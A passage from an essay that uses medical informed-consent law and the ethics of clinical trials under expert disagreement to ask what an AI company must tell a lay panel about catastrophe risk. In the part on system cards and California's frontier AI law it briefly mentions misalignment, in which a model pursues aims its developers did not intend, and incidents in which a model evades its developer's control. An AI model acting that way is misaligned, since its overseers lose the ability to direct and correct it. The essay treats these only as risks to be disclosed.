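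The professional standard, which defers to medical opinion, makes sense for treatment, where a judge is badly placed to choose between schools of medicine, but British courts also used it for warnings. In *Sidaway* (1985) the House of Lords heard the claim of a woman left severely disabled by spinal surgery that carried a 1–2% risk of damage to the spinal column and nerve roots. Most of the judges held that medical opinion should determine, at least primarily, what a surgeon must tell a patient, and she lost. Lord Diplock went furthest, reasoning that the only effect mentioning a risk could have was to put patients off treatment their doctors believed they needed.

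### What a patient would want to know

An American court had already rejected this approach. In February 1959 William Spence, a neurosurgeon in Washington, operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old with severe pain between his shoulder blades. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied that it was no more serious than any other. The next day Canterbury slipped off his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches nine years later. Spence testified that paralysis follows about 1% of these operations even without a fall. He did not think doctors should mention it, because the warning might frighten people away from surgery they needed.

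In the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), Judge Robinson held that the patient's need for information, not medical custom, determines what a doctor must disclose. He doubted that doctors had any real custom about warnings, and feared that courts would mistake the absence of a custom for a custom of silence. A risk is material, he wrote, when a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant in deciding whether to go ahead. The appeal court sent the case back for a jury to consider whether a 1% risk of paralysis met this test. That jury found against Canterbury, according to Cook's *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78*.

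Robinson also considered the subjective standard, under which a doctor must disclose whatever this particular patient would find significant. He thought it ideal for the patient but unfair to the doctor, who cannot read her mind. He saw a similar problem in proving that the doctor's silence caused the harm. An injured patient who testifies that she would have refused the operation is only guessing, and her injury influences the guess. The court therefore asked what a prudent person in her position would have decided.

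Twenty years later, Australian judges brought back part of the subjective standard. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an accident at the age of nine. In 1984 Christopher Rogers, an eye surgeon, advised her that an operation would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore significant sight to it. She questioned him "incessantly" about complications. The day before surgery, she asked whether something could cover her good eye to protect it, but she never asked whether operating on one eye could damage the other. The operation could cause sympathetic ophthalmia, which damages the other eye and follows about one such operation in 14,000, or slightly more often after an old injury like hers. Whitaker developed it and lost the sight in her left eye.

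At the trial, some reputable doctors said they would have warned Whitaker and others said they would not. Under the professional standard, Rogers needed the support of only one group. In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia refused to let medical opinion decide what must be disclosed and upheld her award of $808,564. It adopted the reasonable-patient test and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that the particular patient would likely consider it significant. Whitaker had made her fear for her good eye obvious, so it did not matter that she never asked the exact question.

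The Australian test became British law through the case of Nadine Montgomery, who was small, had diabetes and was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers face a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this risk, although Montgomery had told her more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan thought the risk of serious injury to the baby was very small and believed that if doctors raised it "everyone would ask for a caesarean section". The baby's shoulders got stuck, he was delivered twelve minutes after his head appeared, and lack of oxygen gave him cerebral palsy.

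The Scottish courts decided that Dr McLellan had no duty to warn her patient about shoulder dystocia because they considered only the chance of grave injury to the baby. In fewer than 0.1% of shoulder dystocia cases, the umbilical cord becomes trapped and causes cerebral palsy or death. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that shoulder dystocia was itself an emergency with serious risks for the mother, and that a 9–10% chance of it plainly required a warning. The court also abandoned the professional standard for advice and held that a doctor may not keep quiet to stop a patient from making a choice the doctor thinks unwise. An AI company that withheld its estimate of catastrophe because it expected people to overreact and refuse would be acting for the same reason as McLellan.

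### How small a risk can be and still require a warning

Judges have never agreed on a percentage above which a doctor must disclose a risk. In a footnote to *Canterbury*, Robinson collected decisions from other American courts that show how little the size of a risk determines whether a doctor must disclose it. Several of them appear below with the leading cases, ordered by the size of the risk.

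| Case | Harm | Size of the undisclosed risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stottlemire v. Cawood* | Aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow | 1 in 800,000 | Doctor not liable |
| *Rogers v. Whitaker* | Loss of sight in the good eye | About 1 in 14,000 | Warning required |
| *Starnes v. Taylor* | Perforated oesophagus | 1 in 500 to 1 in 250 | Doctor not liable |
| *Scott v. Wilson* | Loss of hearing | 1% | Warning required |
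| *Canterbury v. Spence* | Paralysis | About 1% | Left to a jury |
| *Yeates v. Harms* | Loss of an eye | 1.5% | Doctor not liable |
| *Sidaway* | Damage to the spine and nerve roots | 1–2% | Claim failed |
| *Bowers v. Talmage* | Death, paralysis or other injury | 3% | Warning required |
| *Montgomery* | Shoulder dystocia | 9–10% | Warning required |

The table shows that a rare harm can require a warning when a more common one does not. Whitaker's risk was about a two-hundredth of the risk in *Yeates v. Harms*, but it threatened her only good eye. The table does not show how a single court would rank these risks, because the courts applied different standards and other facts affected some of the results.

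In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court explained that a percentage alone cannot settle whether a risk is material, because the answer also depends on what the harm would do to the patient's life, how much she values the expected benefit, what alternatives she has and how risky they are. The case is weaker authority for disclosing tiny risks of disaster than people sometimes suppose, because the judges based their decision on a common complication and did not have to decide whether the chance of cerebral palsy alone required a warning. *Rogers v. Whitaker* is stronger authority, and guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, goes as far. In 2008 the council told doctors to mention any serious adverse outcome that might result from treatment, even if the risk was very small.

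In practice, doctors have been inconsistent about which risks are too rare to disclose. In *Legal Disputes over Duties to Disclose Treatment Risks to Patients*, Bismark, Gogos and colleagues (2012) examined 481 Australian disputes over informed consent. In 45 of them the doctor argued that the risk did not need to be mentioned, in 18 of those because it was too rare. These supposedly negligible risks ranged from under 0.01% to over 1%. The researchers expected the undisclosed risks of severe harm to be rarer than those of minor harm, but found no such pattern. Many doctors use 1% as a rule of thumb, which Bismark and colleagues say has no firm basis in law or in evidence about patients' attitudes. They prefer a sliding scale, on which a small chance of catastrophe usually deserves emphasis and a small chance of minor harm does not.

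### Whether the patient must know the odds

None of the leading judgments made consent depend on the patient learning a probability. Rogers was at fault because he never mentioned sympathetic ophthalmia. If he had told Whitaker that the operation could, very rarely, blind her good eye, he would presumably have done his duty without adding that the odds were one in 14,000. The judges also did not ask doctors to explain the science. The UK Supreme Court said that a doctor fails in her duty if she bombards a patient with technical information that the patient cannot reasonably grasp. This partly answers Yampolskiy's objection that nobody can explain AI systems. By the courts' standard, patients need a comprehensible account of what might happen to them, which is much less than an explanation of every parameter.

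The cases still give premise 1 some support. In each of the leading cases, experts could at least roughly estimate the risk, and in *Montgomery* both sides agreed on the 9–10% figure. The Supreme Court left it to the medical profession to say which risks an operation involves, but treated whether to discuss them as a question of the patient's rights. That division works well when the profession can say what the risks are. Because the courts always had an estimate, they did not need to decide how a doctor should describe a deadly risk that some colleagues put at 0.1% and others at 30%.

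Jurisdictions also differ on whether a failure to disclose invalidates consent. The High Court of Australia thought the phrase "informed consent" misleading. In Australian and English law, a patient's consent is valid once she knows in broad terms what the surgeon will do, so operating on a badly informed patient is not an assault, though the surgeon may be negligent. The D.C. Circuit took the stricter view that uninformed consent gives the surgeon no authority to operate. The Australian position resembles what Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent, while the American one is closer to what they call autonomous authorisation. According to the four-premise argument, this more demanding kind of consent is impossible. A court could uphold an approval that did not meet the more demanding standard.

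### What researchers must tell volunteers

Medical research is a closer parallel to AI than surgery is, because researchers do not know the risks of an untested drug. In the United States, the governing rule is 45 CFR 46.116, the consent section of the Common Rule, which many federal agencies apply to research they conduct or fund. Researchers must describe any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts, and any appropriate alternatives that might be better for the volunteer. They must also give the information a reasonable person would want in order to decide. When appropriate, they must state that the treatment may involve currently unforeseeable risks, and promise to report significant new findings that might change the volunteer's mind about taking part.

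If premise 1 applied to research, nobody could consent to the first human trial of a drug. The Common Rule allows such consent, provided that researchers disclose what they do not know. Risks can also remain unknown long after the trials end. Alvaro, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, point out that trials never fully establish a drug's benefits and risks, because they are too short and involve too few people. Chemists first synthesised aspirin in 1897, but nobody realised that it could cause stomach bleeding until 39 years later.

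An AI company may not be able to obtain consent just by adding a sentence about unforeseeable risks. Drug trials use such a sentence, but their volunteers may leave at any time, and the harm falls on a limited number of people. The sentence also covers only risks that nobody can yet identify, whereas many researchers have described an AI catastrophe in detail. Disclosure therefore depends on whether that risk is reasonably foreseeable, which experts dispute for the same reasons that they dispute its probability. Even in ordinary medicine, researchers and regulators have disagreed about which risks are reasonably foreseeable, as they did over SUPPORT, a trial of oxygen levels for premature babies.

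Even when a consent form admits uncertainty, volunteers may not notice it. Alvaro and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which 90% of participants were satisfied with the information they received, but about three-quarters did not understand that the treatments were unproven.

Consent rules also barely cover unknown risks. The D.C. Circuit observed that a doctor cannot disclose a danger he is unaware of, but might have had a duty to discover it. An AI company that honestly says it has no idea how likely a catastrophe is has met the duty to disclose, but may have failed in a duty to find out.

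### Applying the standards to a panel

Suppose a company asks a lay panel to approve a frontier AI system (one of the most capable of its day), and expert estimates of the chance that it causes a catastrophe range from 0.1% to 30%.

Under the professional standard, the company could give the panel almost any estimate within that range. Responsible experts support each end, and the split among Rogers's surgeon colleagues showed how such disagreement protects whoever has to choose. In treatment cases, English judges also require expert opinion to withstand logical analysis, which would exclude an estimate that its author could not defend. But the participants in *Roots of Disagreement* defended their estimates to one another at length and still ended up far apart. The professional standard would therefore permit two companies to give two panels contradictory accounts of the same system. A company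 could follow it to avoid blame without learning what a panel needs to hear.

The UK Supreme Court also objected to the professional standard because doctors who disagree about warnings may differ only in how much they respect their patients. AI experts are not quite in that position, because their disagreement about what to tell the public comes partly from disagreement about what is known. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, would have a scientific reason for not giving the public a probability of catastrophe.

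The reasonable-person standard gives a clearer result. A 0.1% risk is about fourteen times the risk that Rogers should have mentioned, and Whitaker risked losing her sight, whereas a panel member risks dying along with everyone she knows. A reasonable person would attach significance to that risk at 0.1% or at 30%, so the company must disclose it whichever estimate is right. The company could avoid this duty only by arguing that the risk is close to zero, as LeCun does. Justice Gaudron, who wrote separately in *Rogers v. Whitaker*, would have limited the duty to real and foreseeable risks and excluded those that are "far-fetched or fanciful". To rely on that exclusion, a company would have to persuade a court that the risk estimates of most researchers surveyed by AI Impacts were fanciful.

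A panel also makes the subjective standard more practical than it is in a doctor's office. Robinson rejected the standard because doctors cannot know what each patient cares about. A company could not discuss this with eight billion people, but panel members have days to tell it what they care about. One member might accept a 1% risk to her own life but no measurable risk to her grandchildren's, and once she has said this, the company should tell her about anything that bears on it. She does not need to know the technical vocabulary. The UK Supreme Court remarked that patients who know too little to ask specific questions need information most.

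The UK Supreme Court allows a patient to decline to discuss the risks of treatment, just as she may ignore the leaflet that comes with her pills. That is reasonable when the risk is hers, but the same right would be out of place on a panel, because a member who preferred not to know would be choosing ignorance on behalf of others.

### The risks of refusing

A doctor must also describe the alternatives and what will happen without treatment. Lady Hale, who wrote separately in *Montgomery*, said that no one can consider a procedure in isolation from its alternatives. She gave the example of pregnancy, in which the baby must be delivered somehow. Whitaker, by contrast, could have refused her operation and kept the sight in her good eye.

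People who disagree about AI often disagree about which of these cases it resembles. If a panel rejects one company's system and other companies carry on, the risk remains. The panel then needs to know the difference between the risk with approval and the risk without it. The British judge Lord Justice Sedley considered a similar comparison in *Wyatt v Curtis* (2003), which concerned a risk of about 1% that chickenpox in pregnancy would cause significant brain damage in the baby. He said that a patient might well care about a new risk that doubles, or at least increases, the background risk.

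Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the panel approves the system and 9% if it refuses, because rivals will build something similar within a year. Another agrees on the 10% but thinks refusal would start a general slowdown and reduce the risk to 2%. Both would give the same estimate in a survey, but approval adds one percentage point of risk according to the first expert and eight according to the second. Telling the panel only that both say 10% would hide the disagreement that matters most to its decision.

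Refusal also has downsides apart from catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases, rather than bring modest benefits, will count every year of delay in lives lost. A company that described only the dangers of approval would fail the panel, just as a doctor would fail a patient by warning about surgery but not about the untreated illness. Alvaro and colleagues warn of a similar problem in drug regulation, where announcing a possible side effect on inconclusive evidence may lead patients to stop taking medicines that keep them alive.

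The law entitles every surgical patient to information about the risks and lost benefits of refusing treatment. A panel that asked for the same information about refusing AI would find that little exists, because experts have published far fewer estimates of those risks and lost benefits than of catastrophe.

### System cards and published risk assessments as consent forms

AI companies already disclose a good deal, though not to obtain anyone's consent. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, test results and safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 card for its model Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "low". Anthropic raises the subject without being asked, as Robinson said a doctor must, and the technical detail in system cards allows outside experts to challenge such ratings.

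The rating would poorly inform someone deciding whether to accept the risk. Spence called a 1% risk of paralysis "a very slight possibility", and McLellan called the danger to Montgomery's baby very small. Words like these combine an estimate of the risk with a judgment about whether it matters, and the courts left that judgment to the patient. "Low" might mean one in a million to one reader and one in fifty to another, and only the first is below Aaronson's 2% limit.

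The rating also covers only one model, so it does not conflict with the double-digit estimates from Anthropic's own Amodei and Hubinger, which concern AI in general. But someone who saw only the rating would not learn that people at the top of the company think AI is that dangerous, and a reasonable person would probably want to know.

Disclosing a general risk can leave people unaware of a specific harm. In eleven of the Australian disputes, the doctors said they had covered the risk by mentioning a broader one. One doctor had warned a patient about allergic reactions to a drug but not about Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe reaction that blinded him. Similarly, few laypeople who read "misalignment" will think of everyone dying.

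Jackson (2021), in *Challenging the Comparison in Montgomery Between Patients and ‘Consumers Exercising Choices’*, gives reasons to expect little from any standard disclosure document. Even clever, well-educated consumers routinely ignore or misunderstand the information that sellers must give them. Many assume that a website with a privacy policy protects their privacy, when the policy may allow the company to use their data more widely. People might likewise assume that an AI system is safe because it has a safety report. Jackson adds that a doctor must put the patient first and adapt what she says to her, whereas a seller is trying to make a sale. An AI company that reports on its own product is in the seller's position, even if its staff are sincere.

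The disclosure also comes too late. Canterbury's mother reached Washington after his operation and signed a consent form then. A company that publishes a model card at release is likewise telling people about a decision it has already made.

Medical law would not correct these faults, because it mostly applies after harm has occurred. The D.C. Circuit has said that an undisclosed risk has no legal consequence unless it materialises and harms the patient, and no one could bring a claim after human extinction. A duty to publish risk information in advance is therefore more useful for AI than a right to sue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, created such a duty. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and it forbids materially false or misleading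 statements about catastrophic risk.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including one in which the model evades its developer's control. The consent cases also use the word "material", but under the Act the developer assesses the risk, and does not have to consider what a reasonable member of the public would find significant. A company could summarise its assessment accurately without saying whether it was worried about a billion-dollar cyberattack or human extinction.

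Developers may also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Doctors may similarly withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm a patient's health. The UK Supreme Court kept that exception narrow so that doctors could not use it to steer patients towards the treatment the doctors preferred. Some secrecy about AI is easier to justify, since a full account of how a model could help to make a biological weapon would endanger the people it was meant to inform. Trade secrecy protects only the company, and a surgeon could not withhold a material risk to protect a trade secret.

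## What patients and research subjects are told when experts disagree

Medical researchers are often in a harder position than the doctors in the leading disclosure cases, because they run trials to settle questions that the profession still disputes. They have to recruit volunteers while some experts think one treatment is safer and others prefer the alternative. If consent is informed only when the person knows the probability of harm (premise 1), nobody can give informed consent to such a trial.

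### Clinical equipoise

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so a doctor who thinks one treatment is better seems to wrong the patients who receive the other. Ethicists therefore required equipoise, meaning that the investigator must be uncertain which treatment is better. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that this requirement would make almost every trial unethical.

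Freedman called the usual idea of equipoise "theoretical equipoise." It exists only when the evidence for two treatments is exactly balanced, so a single new result or even a hunch can upset it. In a trial, each pair of patients adds as much evidence as any other, so an investigator who worries about continuing near the end should also have worried after the first pair. Freedman described a breast cancer trial that collapsed because it could not recruit enough patients. The investigators blamed much of the shortfall on doctors who already preferred one of the treatments.

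Freedman replaced theoretical equipoise with clinical equipoise, which is genuine disagreement in the expert medical community over which treatment is better. An investigator may strongly prefer one treatment, even for her own family, as long as she recognises that colleagues she considers responsible and competent prefer the other. Freedman also required the trial to be designed so that its results can be expected to resolve the dispute.

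An investigator who tells a patient "we do not know" may mean only that no controlled study has reached statistical significance, but the patient is likely to think that no evidence favours either side. Freedman would have the investigator explain that experts honestly disagree. If she has a definite preference based on more than a hunch, she may be obliged to reveal it and to add that other doctors don't share it. The patient could easily have met an equally competent doctor with the opposite view. After hearing this, he may decide to trust his own doctor and decline to join the trial.

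The patient learns that competent people disagree, what they disagree about and what his own doctor thinks, but he is not given any probabilities. Freedman regarded that as enough for a choice between two treatments that each have expert support. But every patient in such a trial gets a treatment that some competent doctors would have recommended anyway, so the trial is a much weaker test of premise 1 than a chance of extinction is.

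### "Nobody knows" and "the experts disagree"

Evans and London (2006) separate agnosticism from expert disagreement, which Freedman had treated as one. Agnosticism usually arises with a new therapy, when there is too little data for anyone to judge it. In expert disagreement, which they call clinical conflict, doctors have judged the evidence and reached opposite conclusions. Both agnostic and divided experts have reason to investigate further, unlike someone who is indifferent between two cans of cola.

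Evans and London imagine a patient whose doctor recommends treatment A. An equally well-qualified doctor examines him thoroughly and recommends B. Each may even advise him against the other's choice, and the wider profession is split in the same way. Evans and London hold that doctors may offer him a trial that assigns one of the treatments at random if at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend each treatment for him. They argue that refusing him that option would be unjustified paternalism, because it would limit his choices on the basis of one set of opinions. But if he had another illness that A would make worse, the experts would all recommend B, and nobody could properly enrol him in the trial.

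Telling a patient that "nobody knows" is honest only when experts are agnostic. When experts disagree, it hides the fact that some of them would warn him against one of his options. A trial involving premature babies led to a long public dispute over whether researchers had hidden such a warning.

### The SUPPORT trial

Very premature babies often need extra oxygen. Too much can cause retinopathy of prematurity, which is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Too little may kill them or injure their brains. By the early 2000s, American doctors accepted a range of 85–95% for blood oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, but they disagreed about where in the range a baby should be.

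The Surfactant, Positive Pressure, and Oxygenation Randomized Trial (SUPPORT) assigned 1,316 premature infants to an oxygen saturation target of either 85–89% or 91–95%. According to Hurley and Avrakotos, who worked for the research ethics organisation PRIM&R, the researchers were testing whether more babies in the lower range would survive without retinopathy. Both ranges were within the standard of care at the participating hospitals, and the parents gave written consent.

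The investigators published the results in 2010. Babies given higher oxygen developed retinopathy and other eye disease about twice as often, according to the trade article *Informed consent, standard of care debated at OHRP meeting*, but more of the babies given lower oxygen died. In May 2011, someone emailed the US health department's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) to complain that the trial was unethical, according to the department's inspector general (HHS OIG). In March 2013, OHRP found that the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which led the study, had broken the consent rules by failing to describe reasonably foreseeable risks, including blindness and neurological damage. The consumer group Public Citizen also accused the researchers of concealing the true nature and purpose of the research from parents.

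The finding caused such an outcry that the regulator, OHRP, explained itself in a second letter, which HHS published in June 2013. OHRP stressed that it had never questioned the trial's design. It objected to the university's consent form, which mentioned research linking lower oxygen to less retinopathy but did not list this link among the risks, and did not mention any risks from lower oxygen. Recent studies had found no extra deaths at the lower levels, but they were too small to rule out an important increase, and many doctors were still worried enough to avoid the bottom of the range. OHRP concluded that researchers should have told parents about these "real concerns within the medical community".

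Defenders of the trial replied that it had added no risk. The paediatrician and bioethicist John Lantos and his colleagues argued that every baby received accepted care, and that no doctor could have been sure whether random assignment would help or harm a particular baby. Some researchers argued that they had not needed the parents' consent at all. The trade article *OHRP revisits standard of care vs. research issue* reports that a consortium of research centres complained that consent forms were already long and hard to understand. Among bioethicists, Ruth Macklin defended OHRP's finding, while Benjamin Wilfond and others attacked it.

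OHRP's best answer compared the babies' care in the trial with the care they would have received outside it. One hospital normally kept babies' oxygen saturation between 88% and 94%. OHRP estimated that a baby who joined the trial there had a better than one-in-four chance of being kept between 85% and 88%, a range the hospital's own doctors rarely used. Taking part changed that baby's care, but whether it also changed her risk depends on whether the worried doctors were right.

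Lie, Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative effectiveness research*, trace the quarrel to the difference between agnosticism and disagreement. If every expert agreed that the evidence favoured no part of the oxygen range, moving a baby within it could add no foreseeable risk, and Lantos was right. If some experts had reason to fear low oxygen, the trial exposed babies to a danger those experts recognised. Lie and colleagues don't say which was true of SUPPORT. A 2003 commentary that OHRP cited suggests that experts did disagree, because it warned that some neonatal units treated levels above 90% as mandatory and might refuse to join.

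The regulator, OHRP, wanted researchers to tell parents that some doctors feared low oxygen would kill babies, and that joining might move a child into the range those doctors avoided. It did not ask them to give the probability of death, or to disclose every theoretical risk or any risk that taking part could not change. Its standard therefore required much less disclosure than premise 1. The standard was also contested, and OHRP suspended its action against the university while it wrote clearer guidance. Lantos later remarked that experts still could not agree how to quantify the study's risks and benefits even after they had the results.

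### When disagreement cancels out

An ethics review committee must decide whether a trial's risks are reasonable before anyone can ask a patient to join. Lie and colleagues point out that Evans and London's rule does not settle this. The rule concerns what a doctor may offer one patient, but the committee must judge the trial for everyone who might enrol. The committee could adopt one expert group's view of the risk or weigh the evidence itself, but its members usually lack the expertise for either. It could also declare the risk unknowable, but that would end much useful research.

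They recommend that the committee base its judgment on the range of expert opinion, without deciding which expert is right. As an example, they imagine two experts who disagree about the probability of harm from treatments A and B. The treatments work equally well, and the harm is equally severe in every case. Each expert is sure of her own figures, and the committee has no reason to trust one expert more than the other. The averages below give each expert equal weight.

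| Scenario | Risk of A, according to experts 1 and 2 | Risk of B, according to experts 1 and 2 | Average risk | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite estimates | 1%, 2% | 2%, 1% | A 1.5%, B 1.5% | A 2%, B 2% |
| B has a worse worst case | 1%, 2% | 3%, 1% | A 1.5%, B 2% | A 2%, B 3% |
| B has a better best case | 1%, 2% | 2%, 0.5% | A 1.5%, B 1.25% | A 2%, B 2% |
| The hard case | 0.5%, 3% | 2%, 1% | A 1.75%, B 1.5% | A 3%, B 2% |

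When the experts give opposite estimates, a patient who trusts them equally has no reason to prefer either treatment and nothing to lose by being assigned one at random. Lie and colleagues would let a committee call this trial minimal risk, even though every expert believes that half the volunteers will get the more dangerous treatment. In the next scenario the patient has a reason to choose A, and in the one after that a reason to choose B, so random assignment would give some volunteers the option that looks worse.

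Lie and colleagues say that the choice in the hard case depends on how averse to risk the patient is, but their own figures don't quite support this. B has both the lower average risk and the lower worst case, so a cautious patient and one who wants the smallest overall chance of harm would both pick B. Only someone attracted by the chance that A's risk is only 0.5% would gamble on it. More confidence in expert 1 would be a good reason to choose A, which has the lower average risk if the patient thinks expert 1 is more than about 57% likely to be right.

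The opposite estimates are also sensitive to how much the patient trusts each expert. They cancel only if she gives the experts equal weight, and at 60% to 40% she should prefer the treatment that the more trusted expert recommends. Declining to favor either expert therefore assumes that neither deserves more trust. That may be the fairest assumption available to a committee of non-specialists, but it doesn't come from the range of opinion.

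The paper's real example concerns patients who take aspirin to prevent heart attacks and develop a bleeding ulcer. In 2002, American cardiologists' guidelines recommended switching patients who could not tolerate aspirin to another drug, clopidogrel, and rated the evidence for this advice at the highest grade. Specialists in ulcer bleeding doubted the advice because the evidence came mainly from one trial that had not been designed to study such patients. They thought it safer to continue aspirin and add a drug that suppresses stomach acid. Francis Chan, one of the paper's authors, proposed a trial to compare the two treatments, but the ethics committee at first refused because of the guidelines. When the trial ran, aspirin with the acid suppressant proved far better at preventing further bleeding. By 2008, an expert consensus document advised against switching such patients to clopidogrel.

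Lie and colleagues think the committee was wrong to rely on the guidelines alone, and would have been equally wrong to rely on Chan and his supporters, even though Chan's side turned out to be right. They treat the two sides' estimates as opposites that cancel out, but they report no figures from either side, so they are assuming that the estimates were equal in size. The example does show the risk of accepting the most official opinion, since the patients the guidelines were meant to protect were getting the more dangerous treatment.

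### Who counts as an expert

A committee assessing the range of opinion has to decide whose opinions count. Freedman's example is Laetrile, a quack cancer remedy whose supporters put political pressure on researchers to test it. No expert clinicians supported it, so there was no clinical equipoise, and he concluded that a trial would be unethical however much of the public believed in it.

Lie and colleagues count professional societies and groups of researchers at leading institutions as recognised experts. They exclude individuals with idiosyncratic opinions, people who rely on evidence that others do not accept, and anyone with an obvious bias. Researchers who propose a trial do not qualify automatically, even if they are eminent. The disagreement must also be genuine, meaning that all sides recognise some evidence for each treatment but weigh it differently.

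Courts face a similar question when a patient sues a doctor whose methods other doctors reject. Under the American "two schools of thought" doctrine, a doctor is not liable for choosing one respectable school over another. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the doctrine protects a doctor who follows a treatment advocated by a considerable number of recognised and respected professionals in his field. Support from a few eminent dissenters or from many undistinguished ones would therefore not be enough. The court did not say how many professionals count as a considerable number.

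English law requires a doctor's decision to have the support of a responsible body of medical opinion, which need not be large. *Differentiating Negligent Standards of Care in Diagnosis* (Liddell, Skopek and colleagues, 2022) describes *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, in which two doctors thought a patient probably had tuberculosis. They feared it might be Hodgkin's disease, which would kill her unless they caught it early, so they performed risky exploratory surgery without waiting several weeks for the tuberculosis test result. The operation damaged a nerve to her vocal cord, and the test confirmed tuberculosis. Her claim failed because a judge may not choose between bodies of responsible medical opinion. Some trial designs require even less agreement. One that Evans and London discuss allows researchers to assign a patient any treatment that at least one expert represented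 in a computer model considers best for him.

Each of these tests would produce a different panel of AI experts. Lie and colleagues' test would probably exclude both Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's near zero, unless a recognised group held the same view. It would also be hard to apply to central participants in the debate. Many of the leading institutions in AI are the companies whose systems are under review, so they resemble researchers proposing a trial. Superforecasters have no professional standing in AI, yet they supplied some of the best-known low estimates. The requirement to rely on accepted evidence is also hard to apply, because Narayanan and Kapoor deny that there is sound evidence for any probability.

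The Pennsylvania test would remove less of the range. The lowest and highest quarters of answers to the latest AI Impacts survey each came from several hundred published researchers, a considerable number by any ordinary reading. The tests can exclude the most extreme individuals, but the people who qualify still disagree by a factor of 25.

### What doctors do when colleagues disagree

Freedman's standard depends on doctors being willing to tell patients about disagreement. Hamilton, Heaven and colleagues (2016), in *Multidisciplinary team decision-making in cancer and the absent patient*, observed 35 team meetings and 37 clinics at three head and neck cancer centres in the north of England. They recorded what surgeons, oncologists and nurses said to one another about patients before meeting them, and what they then told the patients. They also interviewed 20 patients and nine staff.

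At one meeting, some of the team wanted to treat a 55-year-old man's tonsil cancer with major surgery, and others wanted to use radiotherapy and chemotherapy. They argued about whether to tell him they disagreed, not about which treatment was better. When one surgeon suggested that they see the patient together, a colleague answered that two doctors would only confuse him, and a nurse called it the worst thing they could do to a patient. The first surgeon asked whether they weren't supposed to give patients a choice. Another surgeon said it depended on how they put it to him.

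Many of the staff thought that such disagreements should stay inside the meeting. One surgeon told the researchers that patients should leave with some certainty about their treatment, and that it would be "desperately wrong" for them to think that even the experts didn't know what to do. He meant this kindly, and thought that offering options without a recommendation was abandoning the patient. But keeping disagreements from patients also meant that doctors settled questions about the patients' values without them. Someone choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for throat cancer may have to weigh his voice or his ability to swallow against his chance of survival, and doctors cannot tell from a scan how much each matters to him.

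Even when patients heard about both options, the doctor who described them could influence the choice. One oncologist told a patient that radiotherapy would cause something like sunburn, a sore throat and some problems with swallowing. Another told a similar patient that by the end of six weeks he would be unable to swallow his own saliva. Staff knew that the choice of doctor mattered. At one meeting, an oncologist told his colleagues to send the patient to him if they wanted the patient to have radiotherapy, and to another colleague if they only wanted to keep the patient under observation.

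Three centres in one region are too few to show how common this is. Written policies give a broader picture, but only of what hospitals ask doctors to say. *Qualitative documentary analysis of guidance on information provision and consent* (Ochieng, Richards and colleagues, 2022) covers 113 policies on new surgical procedures from NHS organisations in England and Wales, 22 of which gave no guidance on what to tell patients. Of the other 91, 73 required doctors to mention that the procedure was new, and 58 required them to discuss its uncertainties or its risks and benefits. Only three required them to discuss the evidence for the procedure, or the lack of it.

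Of those 58 policies, 40 copied their wording from a 2003 government circular, which says patients must understand that a procedure's safety and efficacy are uncertain. A surgeon could comply without mentioning that half his colleagues thought the procedure dangerous. The policies require doctors to disclose something like a lack of knowledge, but a patient whose doctors disagree needs to hear what the opposing doctors believe and why.

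### Applying the tables to AI

Suppose a lay panel must approve or refuse a powerful new AI system after hearing from a sceptic and a worried expert. The figures below are invented, though the sceptic's and worried expert's estimates for approval are close to those the two sides in *Roots of Disagreement* gave for AI as a whole. The sceptic thinks refusal is slightly more dangerous than approval, perhaps because the system might help prevent some other disaster.

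| | Sceptic's estimate | Worried expert's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe if the panel approves | 0.1% | 20% | 10.05% |
| Risk of catastrophe if the panel refuses | 0.2% | 5% | 2.6% |

The experts disagree about which choice is safer, as in Lie and colleagues' first scenario, but their estimates do not cancel out. The sceptic thinks approval is safer by a tenth of a percentage point, and the worried expert thinks refusal is safer by fifteen points. If the panel wanted only to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, it would have to be more than 99% sure that the sceptic was right before it approved. Lie and colleagues make the general point that disagreement does not cancel if one group sees a slight difference in risk and another sees a dramatic one.

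The experts' disagreement would cancel out only if some feared refusal as much as others fear approval. An expert might think, for example, that stopping a careful company would let a reckless one take the lead, raising the risk from 5% to 20%. The surveys did not include a question about the effects of refusal, so they don't show how many experts think this. The tables also leave out benefits, which Lie and colleagues assume are equal, and so omit any lives lost to delay. Lie and colleagues concede that it is difficult to combine different outcomes into one measure for a whole population, because people value those outcomes differently.

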